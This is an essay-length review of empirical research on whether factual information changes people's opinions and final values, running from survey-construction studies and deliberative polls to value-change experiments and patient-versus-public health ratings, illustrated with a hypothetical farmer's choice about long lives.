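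Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that surveys help create the values they report. They want survey designers to do this carefully, as "architects" rather than "archaeologists", by breaking a decision into its parts and helping people weigh each one. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports a similar exercise with members of the West German public, who considered the country's long-term energy policy. Their intuitive judgments conflicted substantially with the values that the formal method gave, but they were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so. This is encouraging, though they could have reached consistency by adjusting either set of answers.

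### From prices to final values

None of these experiments measured what people care about for its own sake, and some of the results suggest that such values are steadier than prices. In another version of the scream experiment, Ariely and colleagues used social security numbers as anchors, then had participants rank the noise among ten other annoyances, including missing a bus and dropping an ice cream. The anchors changed the prices but not the ranking. Participants seem to have known how much they disliked the noise compared with other nuisances and were perhaps unsure only how to express that in money.

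*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) suggests why this might be. People cannot know what they want in every situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. On this account, the farmer can construct his opinion of long-lived societies without constructing his love of his family.

The road safety problem is harder to explain this way. Everyone in it presumably wanted fewer deaths and lower costs, but how much money they thought a life was worth depended on the form of the question. If a final value includes its weight against other values, as strict preservation requires, then people without a settled weight have an incomplete final value, not just an incomplete opinion about roads. Sometimes people may lack more than a settled weight. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec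 report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

The most plausible reading is that people usually know what they care about and can make some comparisons, but often have no exact weights.

### What the farmer could discover

Some of the farmer's answers come from values he already has. If the interviewer asks whether he would prefer two healthy centuries to two frail ones, he doesn't need to invent an answer. He could also discover that he has no objection to medicine that lengthens life, if he remembers driving his brother to hospital for a bypass and thanking God for the surgeon.

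But he can't tell from his past whether a grandson should wait a hundred and fifty years to inherit the farm, or how many more years with his family would make up for outliving his appointed span. He can reason about these questions from what he already values, but two equally careful attempts might lead him to different answers.

How much he has to construct depends on the facts. Suppose he has no exact weights for family and the appointed span, but would reject a weight for family outside 3 to 12 or a weight for the appointed span outside 5 to 20. Health stays at 10. In the original scoring example, long lives always gained one unit on family and lost one on the appointed span, so their score is lowest when family has a weight of 3 and the appointed span 20, and highest when family has a weight of 12 and the appointed span 5.

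| Probability of long health | Lowest score | Highest score | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −32 | −8 | No |
| 0.8 | −7 | +17 | Depends on the weights he forms |
| 0.95 | +0.5 | +24.5 | Yes |

When he expects long frailty, at 0.3, his answer is no whatever weights he forms, so the interviewer can discover it. After good medical news, at 0.8, his values no longer settle the question, and he has to decide, perhaps for the first time, how much his family and his appointed span matter to him. After even better news, at 0.95, his values settle it again, and the answer is yes. The view that information changes only a person's choice of means therefore describes him well enough at 0.3 and 0.95, but not at 0.8.

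The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work on informed consent Slovic discusses, argues that patients often construct their preferences while a doctor informs them, so the doctor helps to make those preferences and cannot just supply facts. MacLean wants doctors to do this knowingly, through a longer exchange with the patient and without dominating it, but he offers no simple rules. At 0.8, an interviewer who talked mostly about great-grandchildren might leave the farmer with a weight of 12 for family, and one who talked mostly about the churchyard might leave him with 20 for the appointed span. Neither interviewer would have replaced a weight he already had, and in both cases he could believe that he had always felt that way.

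## What happens to policy opinions when people learn facts

Researchers have put real people in something like the farmer's position by telling them facts about executions, taxes or vaccines and then asking their opinions. If information changes only which means people favor, their opinions should change because their beliefs have changed. But people at a briefing can also be reminded of things they already knew, moved by how a fact is presented, or seated with strangers who disagree with them. Any of these might change an opinion even if the facts themselves had little effect.

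### Justice Marshall's prediction

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that the Court should ask what Americans would think of the penalty "in the light of all information presently available", whatever they told pollsters. He thought they knew little about it, and that most would reject it if they learned, for example, that it deterred murder no better than prison did. Marshall was applying the idea of an informed preference to a whole public, and researchers can test his prediction.

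Marshall conceded that a wish for retribution might be harder to change. Evidence about deterrence could persuade someone who supports executions because he thinks they prevent murders, but not someone who thinks murderers deserve to die whatever the effects.

Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested the prediction in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (1976). They asked 181 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, for their opinions on the death penalty before and after reading essays. Some people read about practical matters such as deterrence, some read about humanitarian objections, and a control group read about something else. The practical information reduced support for the death penalty, and people who wanted retribution changed less, as Marshall had expected.

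Support for the death penalty fell among students who took the criminologist Robert Bohm's term-long university course on the subject. But when Bohm, Vogel and Maisto questioned them again two or three years later for *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion: A Panel Study* (1993), their opinions had moved most of the way back to where they started.

If the former students had forgotten the facts, their return to their earlier opinions is what one would expect from people whose ends never changed, like the farmer who goes back to "no" when the interviewer withdraws the medical evidence. If they still remembered the facts, something else about the course, such as the teacher or the other students, had probably been sustaining their changed opinions.

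In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983), Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked supporters of the death penalty directly whether they would still support it if it deterred no better than life imprisonment, and most said yes. For those people, deterrence was not the main reason, or at least not a necessary one, so there was little for Marshall's facts to correct.

### Concern about inequality and support for taxes

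Economists have run similar experiments on redistribution, with larger samples. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) recruited about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half entered their household income and saw where it placed them among other households, and what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They also saw a chart on which the economy had grown faster in periods of high top tax rates, and a slide explaining that the estate tax, which falls on inheritances, applied only to the largest 0.1 per cent of estates. The other half went straight to the questions.

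| | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Says inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| Says inequality has increased | 74% | +12 points |
| Would raise taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Would raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Preferred tax rate for the richest 1 per cent | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Would raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |

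The information closed more than a third of the gap between liberals and conservatives on whether inequality is a very serious problem, but less than a tenth of the gap on the top tax rate. It had no significant effect on support for food stamps. (The sample was younger and more liberal than the country, and more people gave up partway through when they had the information to read, 20 per cent against 9.)

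In further surveys, Kuziemko and colleagues investigated why concern did so little to change policy views. People may not have trusted the government to fix the problem, and the information itself had reduced the share who did from 16 to 13 per cent. Or they may not have connected the problem with the policy. When the researchers showed how food stamps and the minimum wage help a poor family, support for both rose, although participants became no more likely to call poverty a very serious problem. This result fits the view that people's ends are fixed, since participants seem to have lacked a belief about means.

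Results on the estate tax fit that view less well. Kuziemko and colleagues showed a new sample of 1,777 people either the original slide alone, which had a picture of a mansion and said that the tax could help "level the playing field", or four dry sentences on who pays. Among people shown neither, only 12 per cent picked the right answer when asked what share of people who die are subject to the tax, slightly worse than guessing. The dry version raised that figure by 38 points and the original slide by 32, yet support for raising the tax rose by only 11 points with the dry version and by 29 with the slide.

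So the fact alone does not account for the change. Part of the extra effect may have come from a belief that nobody measured, because the phrase about the playing field is a claim about what the tax achieves, and some people may have believed it. The picture, however, contained no information about the tax.

Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018), in *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*, tested the effects of changing people's beliefs about social mobility. Their experiment covered 8,585 people in France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some watched two short animations saying that poor children are extremely likely to stay poor and rich children to stay rich. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 children born in the poorest fifth of families would still be in the poorest fifth as adults.

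The animations raised that estimate by 9.7 children. They had almost no average effect on an index of nine policy questions, which rose by 0.013 on a standardised scale (standard error 0.009). But left-wing participants moved by 0.052 and right-wing ones by 0.006, though both groups had changed their estimates by similar amounts, 10.2 and 11.1 children. The right-wing participants also became less inclined to think that the government had the tools to make opportunities more equal.

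Alesina and colleagues think that the two sides differed because they already held different views of government. That is plausible, but left-wing participants may also have given equal opportunity more weight, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from their votes on policy. Not all the participants were better informed at the end. The animations gave no figures, and Europeans already tended to overestimate how many poor children stay poor, so the message may have made some of their beliefs less accurate. When the researchers questioned 815 of the Americans again a week later, about three-fifths of the change in belief remained.

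### Learning and priming

Opinions can change without anyone learning anything. Bringing something to mind can affect a person's answers, which psychologists call priming. In one of their follow-up surveys, Kuziemko and colleagues asked people whether politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their largest contributors. About 90 per cent agreed, so the idea was almost certainly not new to most of them. Answering this and similar questions, and seeing an unflattering international ranking of government transparency, reduced people's support for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor.

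Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, recommend measuring what people believe before informing them, to help tell learning from priming. Suppose one man thinks that 40 per cent of estates pay the estate tax and another thinks that 1 per cent do, and both then read that the true figure is 0.1 per cent. If their opinions change because of what they learned, the first man's should change more, since his estimate was further from the truth. If reading the figure merely got them thinking about rich heirs, there is no particular reason for the first man's opinion to change more.

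Asking beforehand also helps when people are wrong in opposite directions. Haaland and colleagues mention an experiment in which Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had placed themselves too high and others too low, so the information moved their beliefs in opposite directions, and averaging over everyone would understate its effect.

Because the method asks people the same question twice, they may guess what the researcher hopes to see, or may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Haaland and colleagues cite two checks that found little sign of these problems.

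A larger difficulty for the farmer's interviewer is that this test distinguishes learning from priming, but not a change in people's final values from a change in their views about how to serve those values. The man who believed that 40 per cent of estates pay gets the bigger surprise. It may also make him angrier, and the anger may lead him to care more about equality. His opinion would then change more than the second man's, which is the test's sign of learning, but part of the change would be in his final values.

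### A weekend of deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, a more thorough way to inform people than fifteen minutes online. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. They bring them together for a weekend of moderated discussion in small groups, with a chance to question experts, and then survey the participants again.

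The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). Participants and a control group who stayed at home answered the same questions before and after the event. The participants changed their views a great deal, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. For instance, the share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

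The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused these changes, but it doesn't show which part of the weekend did. A participant who stopped supporting the immigration proposal might have learned what it would cost to enforce. He might also have spent two days beside a woman whose parents the policy would have deported, and come to care more about people like them.

If knowledge explains the changes in opinion, people who learned more should have changed more. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) found roughly this at a weekend event on crime in Britain. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) tested five possible mechanisms at a Europe-wide event on immigration and climate change, but they explained little of the change in opinion. Even a strong correlation between learning and opinion change would leave some doubt,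 because nobody assigns people at random to learn more. The participants who learned the most facts may also have listened most closely to other people's stories, which could have changed their opinions instead.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an event in New Haven, Connecticut, that came closer to isolating the effect of discussion. Half the participants discussed an airport expansion first, and the other half started with a plan for towns to share tax revenue. Everyone had received the same invitation and briefing, so the researchers could compare the halves to see what discussing a topic did. Discussion had a large effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, and only a slight effect on views about the airport, which was already a local controversy. This is what one would expect if people form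 many of their opinions during discussion, but also if they had more to learn about revenue sharing.

It is unclear how long such changes last. About a year after America in One Room, participants still voted differently from the control group. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, so it does not show that participants kept the opinions they had formed. According to Kuziemko and colleagues, the effects of the British weekend had disappeared ten months later, and those of a similar exercise on campaign finance had faded within ten days. In their own estate tax study, 58 per cent of the original effect remained a month later among the 145 people who answered again, but those were only 14 per cent of the people they had tried to reach.

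### Why a stable average can mislead

All these studies mainly report how groups changed, but an experiment on covid vaccines in Taiwan shows how much a group figure can leave out. For *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, Lin and Tung (2026) recruited 1,066 people through Facebook advertisements in November 2021. Participants stated their beliefs about the efficacy and side effects of five vaccines and rated how much they wanted each one, from 0 to 100. They then ranked the vaccines by how much they would like to read about them, and chose up to three to read about. A random draw determined whether they saw the reports they had chosen, the reports on their top three, or reports on three random vaccines. Finally, they answered the original questions again.

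The average rating rose by 0.03 points, from 66.09 to 66.12, but individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 10.12 points. If one person moves from 40 to 50 and another from 80 to 70, the average stays at 60 although both have changed their minds. Someone who looked only at the average would therefore conclude that the information had not changed people's preferences.

The second figure doesn't prove that the information changed everyone, either. People don't rate things precisely, and someone whose feelings haven't changed may rate a vaccine 62 the first time and 70 the second. Suppose that nobody's real preference changed, but each answer contained a random error, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 points. The average absolute change would then be 9 × 2/√π, or about 10.2 points, slightly more than the experiment found. Lin and Tung acknowledge that not paying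 people for accurate answers may have added noise.

Their results for the separate groups of vaccines suggest that noise matters a good deal.

| How much the person wanted the report | Did they get it? | Average change in rating | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it | Yes | +1.71 | 8.32 |
| Chose it | No | −1.04 | 9.68 |
| Ranked it in the top three but didn't choose it | Yes | −1.85 | 11.90 |
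| Ranked it in the top three but didn't choose it | No | −0.03 | 9.11 |
| Ranked it lower | Yes | −1.10 | 13.40 |
| Ranked it lower | No | −0.75 | 10.99 |

Ratings of vaccines that people had read nothing about still moved by 9 to 11 points. Some of this movement may reflect real changes in opinion, since a good report on Moderna might raise someone's opinion of Pfizer, which uses the same technology. Lin and Tung found spillovers of this kind in people's beliefs. Measuring the noise properly would have required a randomly chosen group who answered twice and read nothing in between.

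Changes in beliefs explained only a little of the change in people's vaccine ratings. When someone's estimate of a vaccine's efficacy rose by ten points, their rating rose by about 0.8 on average. Changes in beliefs about efficacy, hospitalisation and side effects, together with which reports people wanted and received and some facts about their background, accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how ratings changed. The other 95 per cent could be noise or the effect of beliefs that nobody asked about. It could also reflect some people coming to care more about side effects, but the data can't identify them.

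Reports also had more effect when people had asked for them, which the overall average doesn't show. Among vaccines that people had asked to read about, getting the report raised the rating by 2.77 points compared with not getting it. For the other vaccines, the estimated effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. Reports were assigned at random, so the difference isn't just due to keen people being easier to persuade. Beliefs also changed more in response to reports people had asked for, even when the reports were equally surprising.

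Lin and Tung's main explanation is that people sensibly ask for information they expect to be useful. Wishful thinking may also contribute, since the extra effect on beliefs appeared when a report was better than the person had expected but not clearly when it was worse. People mostly chose to hear about vaccines they already knew and thought effective. If the farmer could choose which long-lived societies to hear about, he might likewise choose the ones closest to his own way of life and like them more afterward. A description of an unfamiliar society would persuade him less.

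### From opinions to final values

When researchers assign information at random, they can show that it changed people's opinions, at least on average and when presented the way they presented it. But people mostly want vaccines and taxes as means to other ends, so new beliefs could account for the whole change without any change in their values, as they did for the councillor.

An unchanged opinion also doesn't necessarily mean that a person's values are unchanged. In the experiment on inequality, people came to want a more active government but trusted the government less, and these changes would push their support for redistribution in opposite directions. Someone who came to care more about the poor but lost faith in the programmes that help them might give the same answer about food stamps as before.

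The question in these experiments that comes closest to a final value is whether inequality is a very serious problem. The share of participants who said it was rose by 10 percentage points after they saw the figures. They may have been judging a bigger problem by the same standard, since the information also convinced more of them that inequality had grown. Or they may have come to mind the same amount of inequality more. Asking them before and after they saw the figures how serious a problem it would be if the top 1 per cent earned a fifth of all income would help to separate these explanations, much as fixing the chance of pollution did for the councillor.

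Ellsworth and Ross's question about deterrence works the same way, but they asked it only once. If Bohm's students had answered it at the start and end of the course and again three years later, their answers would have shown whether the course changed only what they believed about executions or also how much they wanted retribution.

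## Whether basic values move

Even when people are asked how serious inequality is, their answers depend on both what they believe about it and how much they mind it. Psychologists who study values try to avoid this ambiguity by asking what matters to people in general, without mentioning specific issues such as taxes or executions. Many use a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

### What Schwartz's survey measures

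Respondents to the original survey rate 56 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers combine the items into ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone else and for nature. The farmer's love of his family would count as benevolence, and his wish to accept the lifespan allotted to him would count as tradition.

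Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, placing those that favour the same choices side by side and those that conflict on opposite sides. If a woman's boss tells her to do something she objects to, she can comply, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction. Conformity is therefore next to security and across from self-direction. Similarly, power and achievement are across from universalism and benevolence.

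The raw ratings can mislead because some people give high numbers to everything. Suppose a woman rates benevolence 5, tradition 4 and power 3, and a year later, in a better mood, rates them 6, 5 and 4. She may only be using the scale more generously, rather than valuing all three more. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues therefore subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings. The woman then scores +1, 0 and −1 both times, which shows no change.

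This correction makes every score relative to the respondent's average. If her rating of power alone rose from 3 to 6, her average would rise from 4 to 5, and her benevolence score would fall from +1 to 0 even though she still rated benevolence 5. The effect is smaller with ten values. Relative scores suit the definition of strict preservation, which concerns the weight of each value against the others. The correction doesn't remove random error, such as when a respondent hesitates between 4 and 5 and chooses differently each time.

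### How stable the ratings are

Researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if the earlier answers do not predict the later ones. It does not detect a change that affects everyone equally. According to Bardi and colleagues, earlier studies of people with no particular changes in their lives found correlations of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years.

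*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which followed a panel of adults from 2008 to 2020, found lower correlations, averaging about 0.54 between surveys one year apart, 0.53 between surveys three years apart and 0.44 over the twelve years.

The correlation was 0.54 after one year and hardly lower after three. If people's values had really changed enough in one year to reduce it to 0.54, it should have been far lower after three, so most of the shortfall from 1 is probably random error. The figures roughly fit a simple model in which error alone limits the correlation to 0.55 and people's real positions correlate at 0.98 from one year to the next. If real change accumulates evenly, those positions would correlate at 0.98¹², or about 0.8, over twelve years. This suggests that panel members' values moved much less than their answers did.

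Other studies have found similar results, with exceptions. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports correlations of about 0.50 between surveys in a German panel that began in 1990, when the participants were 21 on average. Stability tended to increase with age. For conservation, which combines tradition, conformity and security, the correlation rose from 0.46 between the first two surveys to 0.72 between the last two. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (2014) found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23, but used different lists of values, so the results evidently depend on the measure.

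In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. If that holds for the farmer, his regard for tradition should be among the last of his values to change.

### Change after life events

People's values change when their lives change. Bardi and colleagues found more value change in people who had been through more life-changing events, and age made little difference once they controlled for those events. The changes also tended to follow Schwartz's circle. Among 811 school students in Germany and neighbouring countries, power and achievement became more important over nine months, while benevolence and universalism became less important.

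The causes of such changes are hard to identify. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, ask whether people's values already fit a new way of life when they choose it or come to fit it afterwards. Ye, Bardi and Ng (2025), in *Happiness may Shape What We Value*, tracked students starting university in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom to see whether well-being affects values. If it does, a good year between two interviews could change a person's values, regardless of what the interviewer told them.

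An event can also change the ratings by giving people information. Bardi and colleagues describe a study in which people surveyed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 rated security as more important than an earlier group had. The rating later returned to its previous level. The people surveyed after the attacks may have come to care more about safety, or they may only have thought that it now needed more attention. Schwartz's ratings are closer to final values than opinions about taxes are, but beliefs can still affect them.

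### Rokeach and the television test

Milton Rokeach, who studied values before Schwartz did, thought that people change their values when they notice an inconsistency in themselves. In his self-confrontation experiments of the late 1960s, students ranked eighteen values and then saw how other students had ranked them. The experimenter pointed out that those students had put freedom far above equality, and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Equality rose in the participants' rankings and was still higher more than a year later. They were also more likely than a control group to respond when a civil rights organisation wrote inviting them to join.

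Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube tested the method on television in 1979 and described the results in *The Great American Values Test* (1984). Stations in one part of Washington state broadcast a half-hour programme that showed viewers how Americans ranked freedom, equality and the beauty of nature. A nearby city that didn't receive the programme served as a comparison. People who watched without interruption came to rank those values higher, and some weeks later they gave more money in response to letters soliciting for related causes. But viewers chose whether to watch and whether to keep watching, so those who watched without interruption may have been more open to change.

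In both cases people learned a fact about how others ranked their values, but they were also given an unflattering interpretation of it. Rokeach himself attributed the change to the resulting discomfort. Someone who thinks basic values are fixed could add that the students had always cared about fairness and discovered that their rankings didn't reflect it.

### Information, exercises and pressure

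Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change the values in Schwartz's theory. Most succeeded to a small or medium degree. The tasks below differ in what they added to information. (An effect of 0.5 means half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary.)

| What participants did | What the task added to information | Effect | Follow-up |
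|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message attacking equality | Persuasion | Equality rated less favourably | None |
| Read that a value such as ambition belongs to human nature, or that society produces it | Little | Rated higher as part of human nature | None |
| Listed reasons why concern for others does or doesn't matter | An exercise, with no new facts | Concern for others rose | None |
| Compared their rankings with invented rankings by peers, read an essay and explained the peers' view | Social pressure and an exercise | Target values rose and opposite ones fell | None |
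| Read evidence about kindness, recalled being kind and wrote an essay promoting kindness | Persuasion and exercises | Concern for others rose by 0.53 | 0.43 after four weeks |
| Imagined how it would feel to fulfil each value | An exercise, with no new facts | Ratings rose | Three values still higher after three months |

The two changes that lasted both involved exercises. Nobody checked how long the effects of reading last, so this doesn't show that they fade faster. Russo and colleagues note that only these two studies provide any evidence about duration. They also warn that journals may have rejected experiments that failed, and that most of the participants were undergraduates.

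The experiment on human nature, by Paul Bain and colleagues, comes closest to testing information alone. Participants read a short description, and their ratings of values differed depending on its content. But they rated the values only after reading, so the experiment compares groups and can't show how any individual changed. The description was also about values themselves, and someone who reads that ambition is part of human nature may take this as a reason to approve of it. That is different from learning a fact about long-lived societies and coming to care more about family.

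Participants who only listed reasons changed their ratings without receiving any information, so changed ratings alone don't show that information changes values. The psychologists who ran that experiment think that people hold many shared values without having considered why, so thinking about the reasons can change those values. An interviewer who asks the farmer why family matters to him might change his answer before describing any society.

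### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

People may also report different values without changing their behavior, so a trial that tracked what students bought for lunch is useful. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a film containing factory-farm footage. The other group did similar work on charitable giving.

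About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The effect seemed to last at least several weeks. A second measure, using $10 restaurant vouchers, showed no difference, but students redeemed only a third of the vouchers.

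Students' stated views only weakly predicted what they bought. The correlation between agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was −0.13. The charity article did not produce a similar change of mind. It argued against spending on luxuries, but its readers were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat.

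The authors disagreed about what had worked. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a larger part. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested some of these explanations in a second trial. This time all 730 students studied meat ethics, about half of them watched the film in class, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Among students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no detectable difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent with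 the film and from 30 to 25 per cent without it. Therise without the film was barely significant, and the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. Purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian.

So neither the film nor a vegetarian teacher seems to have been necessary. That leaves the article and the discussion, and in the discussion students still faced classmates who might disapprove of what they ate. Social influence had some effect on opinion, since students whose assistants called themselves vegetarian condemned meat more than those whose assistants said they were not.

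Schwitzgebel and his co-authors describe a trial by Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante that used a more factual lesson. Economics students spent about 55 minutes learning how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet benefits health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

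None of these trials shows that anyone's final values changed. A student who had always cared about animals might stop buying chicken after learning how chickens live, and one who wants to be healthy might stop after learning how diet affects health.

### How often answers change without any informing

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

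The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Although they received no new information about kidneys between sessions, on average they departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

A study that asked each question only twice would record even more changes. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, the probability that two of their answers differ is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. If they depart from it 6 per cent of the time, the probability is about 11 per cent. An interviewer who briefed such people between the two answers might mistake all of these changes for an effect of the briefing.

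To test whether the changes were meaningful, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each person and session that estimated how much weight the person gave to each detail about the patients. They could then distinguish people whose answers varied while their weights stayed the same from people whose weights also changed.

Some participants gradually relied on fewer details. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, as the view that people construct their preferences would predict, or they may have got tired and started taking short cuts. Both would produce the same choices, so the models couldn't show which had happened. Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave to different details. They may have had no settled view, treated each case separately or paid little attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their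 reasons as well as record their choices.

### An experiment that would settle more

To show that information alone changes final values, researchers would have to give relevant facts to one randomly chosen group and unrelated facts to another, without discussion, exercises, films or news of what other people think. Before and after, they would ask both groups questions that specify which facts to assume, as in the councillor's case, such as how much more they would pay for eggs if caged hens suffered severely, and how much more if the hens suffered only slightly. It would be evidence of a change in final values if the informed group's answers changed more than the other group's, the difference was still present weeks later, and changes in people's other beliefs couldn't explain it.

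None of the studies here meets that standard. Bain's experiment has no earlier ratings and no follow-up. The meat trials measured a lasting effect on behaviour but didn't hold beliefs about animals fixed. Rokeach produced the longest-lasting changes, but he did so by making people uncomfortable with themselves.

These gaps don't show that facts leave final values unchanged, and neither would a null result from one short briefing. Russo and colleagues think lasting change probably requires people to have their values challenged gradually and repeatedly. The farmer's interviewer, who comes back evening after evening, would come closer to that than any of the experiments that relied on reading alone.

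## Whether a description can stand in for experience

The farmer will only hear about long lives without living one, however often the interviewer returns. Sobel's doubts about mere reports of a life, and Paul's about transformative experience, suggest that the farmer would miss something important. The closest thing to a test comes from medicine, where researchers ask both patients and healthy people who have never had an illness to judge it. Sometimes they also ask people to predict how they will feel, then follow them to see how they do feel.

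Patients usually rate life with their condition higher than healthy people do when they imagine it. *Adaptation and illness severity* notes that people with disabilities report being about as happy as other people, who tend to imagine that life with a disability would be miserable.

The difference matters in practice because some health services use the public's ratings to decide which treatments to pay for. Suppose the public rates a year of life with paralysis at 0.5, where 1 is full health and 0 is death, while patients rate it at 0.8. Keeping a paralysed woman alive for 10 years counts as 5 healthy years by the public's rating and 8 by the patients'.

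### Why patients and the public disagree

Healthy people may be bad at predicting what life with a disability would be like. Someone who imagines being paralysed thinks about stairs and wheelchairs, and forgets breakfast, the news and her sister's phone calls, which would go on much as before. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. She may also picture the terrible first weeks and overlook how much people adapt.

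Alternatively, patients may have come to value different things. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2013) describes "reprioritisation", in which a patient who used to judge her quality of life mainly by her physical health comes to think that physical health matters less. Or patients may use the rating scale differently, which researchers call recalibration. A woman of seventy may rate her health 7 out of 10 because she is comparing herself with other people her age.

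| Explanation for the gap | Would a better description close it? |
|---|---|
| The public thinks only about what the illness takes away | Yes, if it covers the rest of the day |
| The public overlooks adaptation | Yes, if it covers the later years |
| Patients' values have changed | Not unless it changes the public's values too |
| Patients use the scale differently | No, but there may be no real disagreement |

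According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, patients do use scales differently, but research suggests that this can't be the main reason for the gap. It is also hard to tell a change in how patients use a scale from a change in how content they are. *Response shifting* covers 14 interview studies, and the researchers in ten of them saw signs of recalibration. Many patients had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. A woman on dialysis who rates her life 8 because she expects less from it may be using the scale differently, but she may also be more content than she was.

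The time trade-off avoids rating scales by having people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. If the farmer would accept 20 healthy years in place of 25 years with severe arthritis, a year with the arthritis gets a value of 20/25, or 0.8. A year means the same to everyone, so recalibration should be less of a problem.

Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout used both methods with 44 Dutch patients who had injured their spinal cords an average of about eleven weeks before the first interview. Patients valued their present health at three interviews, and at the first two they also predicted how they would value their health once they were living at home.

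| | Early in rehabilitation | Before discharge | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, present health | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Time trade-off, prediction for home | 0.61 | 0.68 | |
| Rating scale, present health | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Rating scale, prediction for home | 0.76 | 0.75 | |

On the time trade-off, patients' average prediction was close to what they later reported, but on the rating scale they had expected more improvement. Once home, they rated their earlier health at 0.59, though they had rated it at 0.67 at the time. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that patients had foreseen their adaptation and had come to use the rating scale differently.

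This is encouraging about prediction, but these patients, unlike healthy people, had already lived with their injuries for weeks. The predictions were accurate on average, but individual errors were large, and they were larger on the time trade-off than on the rating scale.

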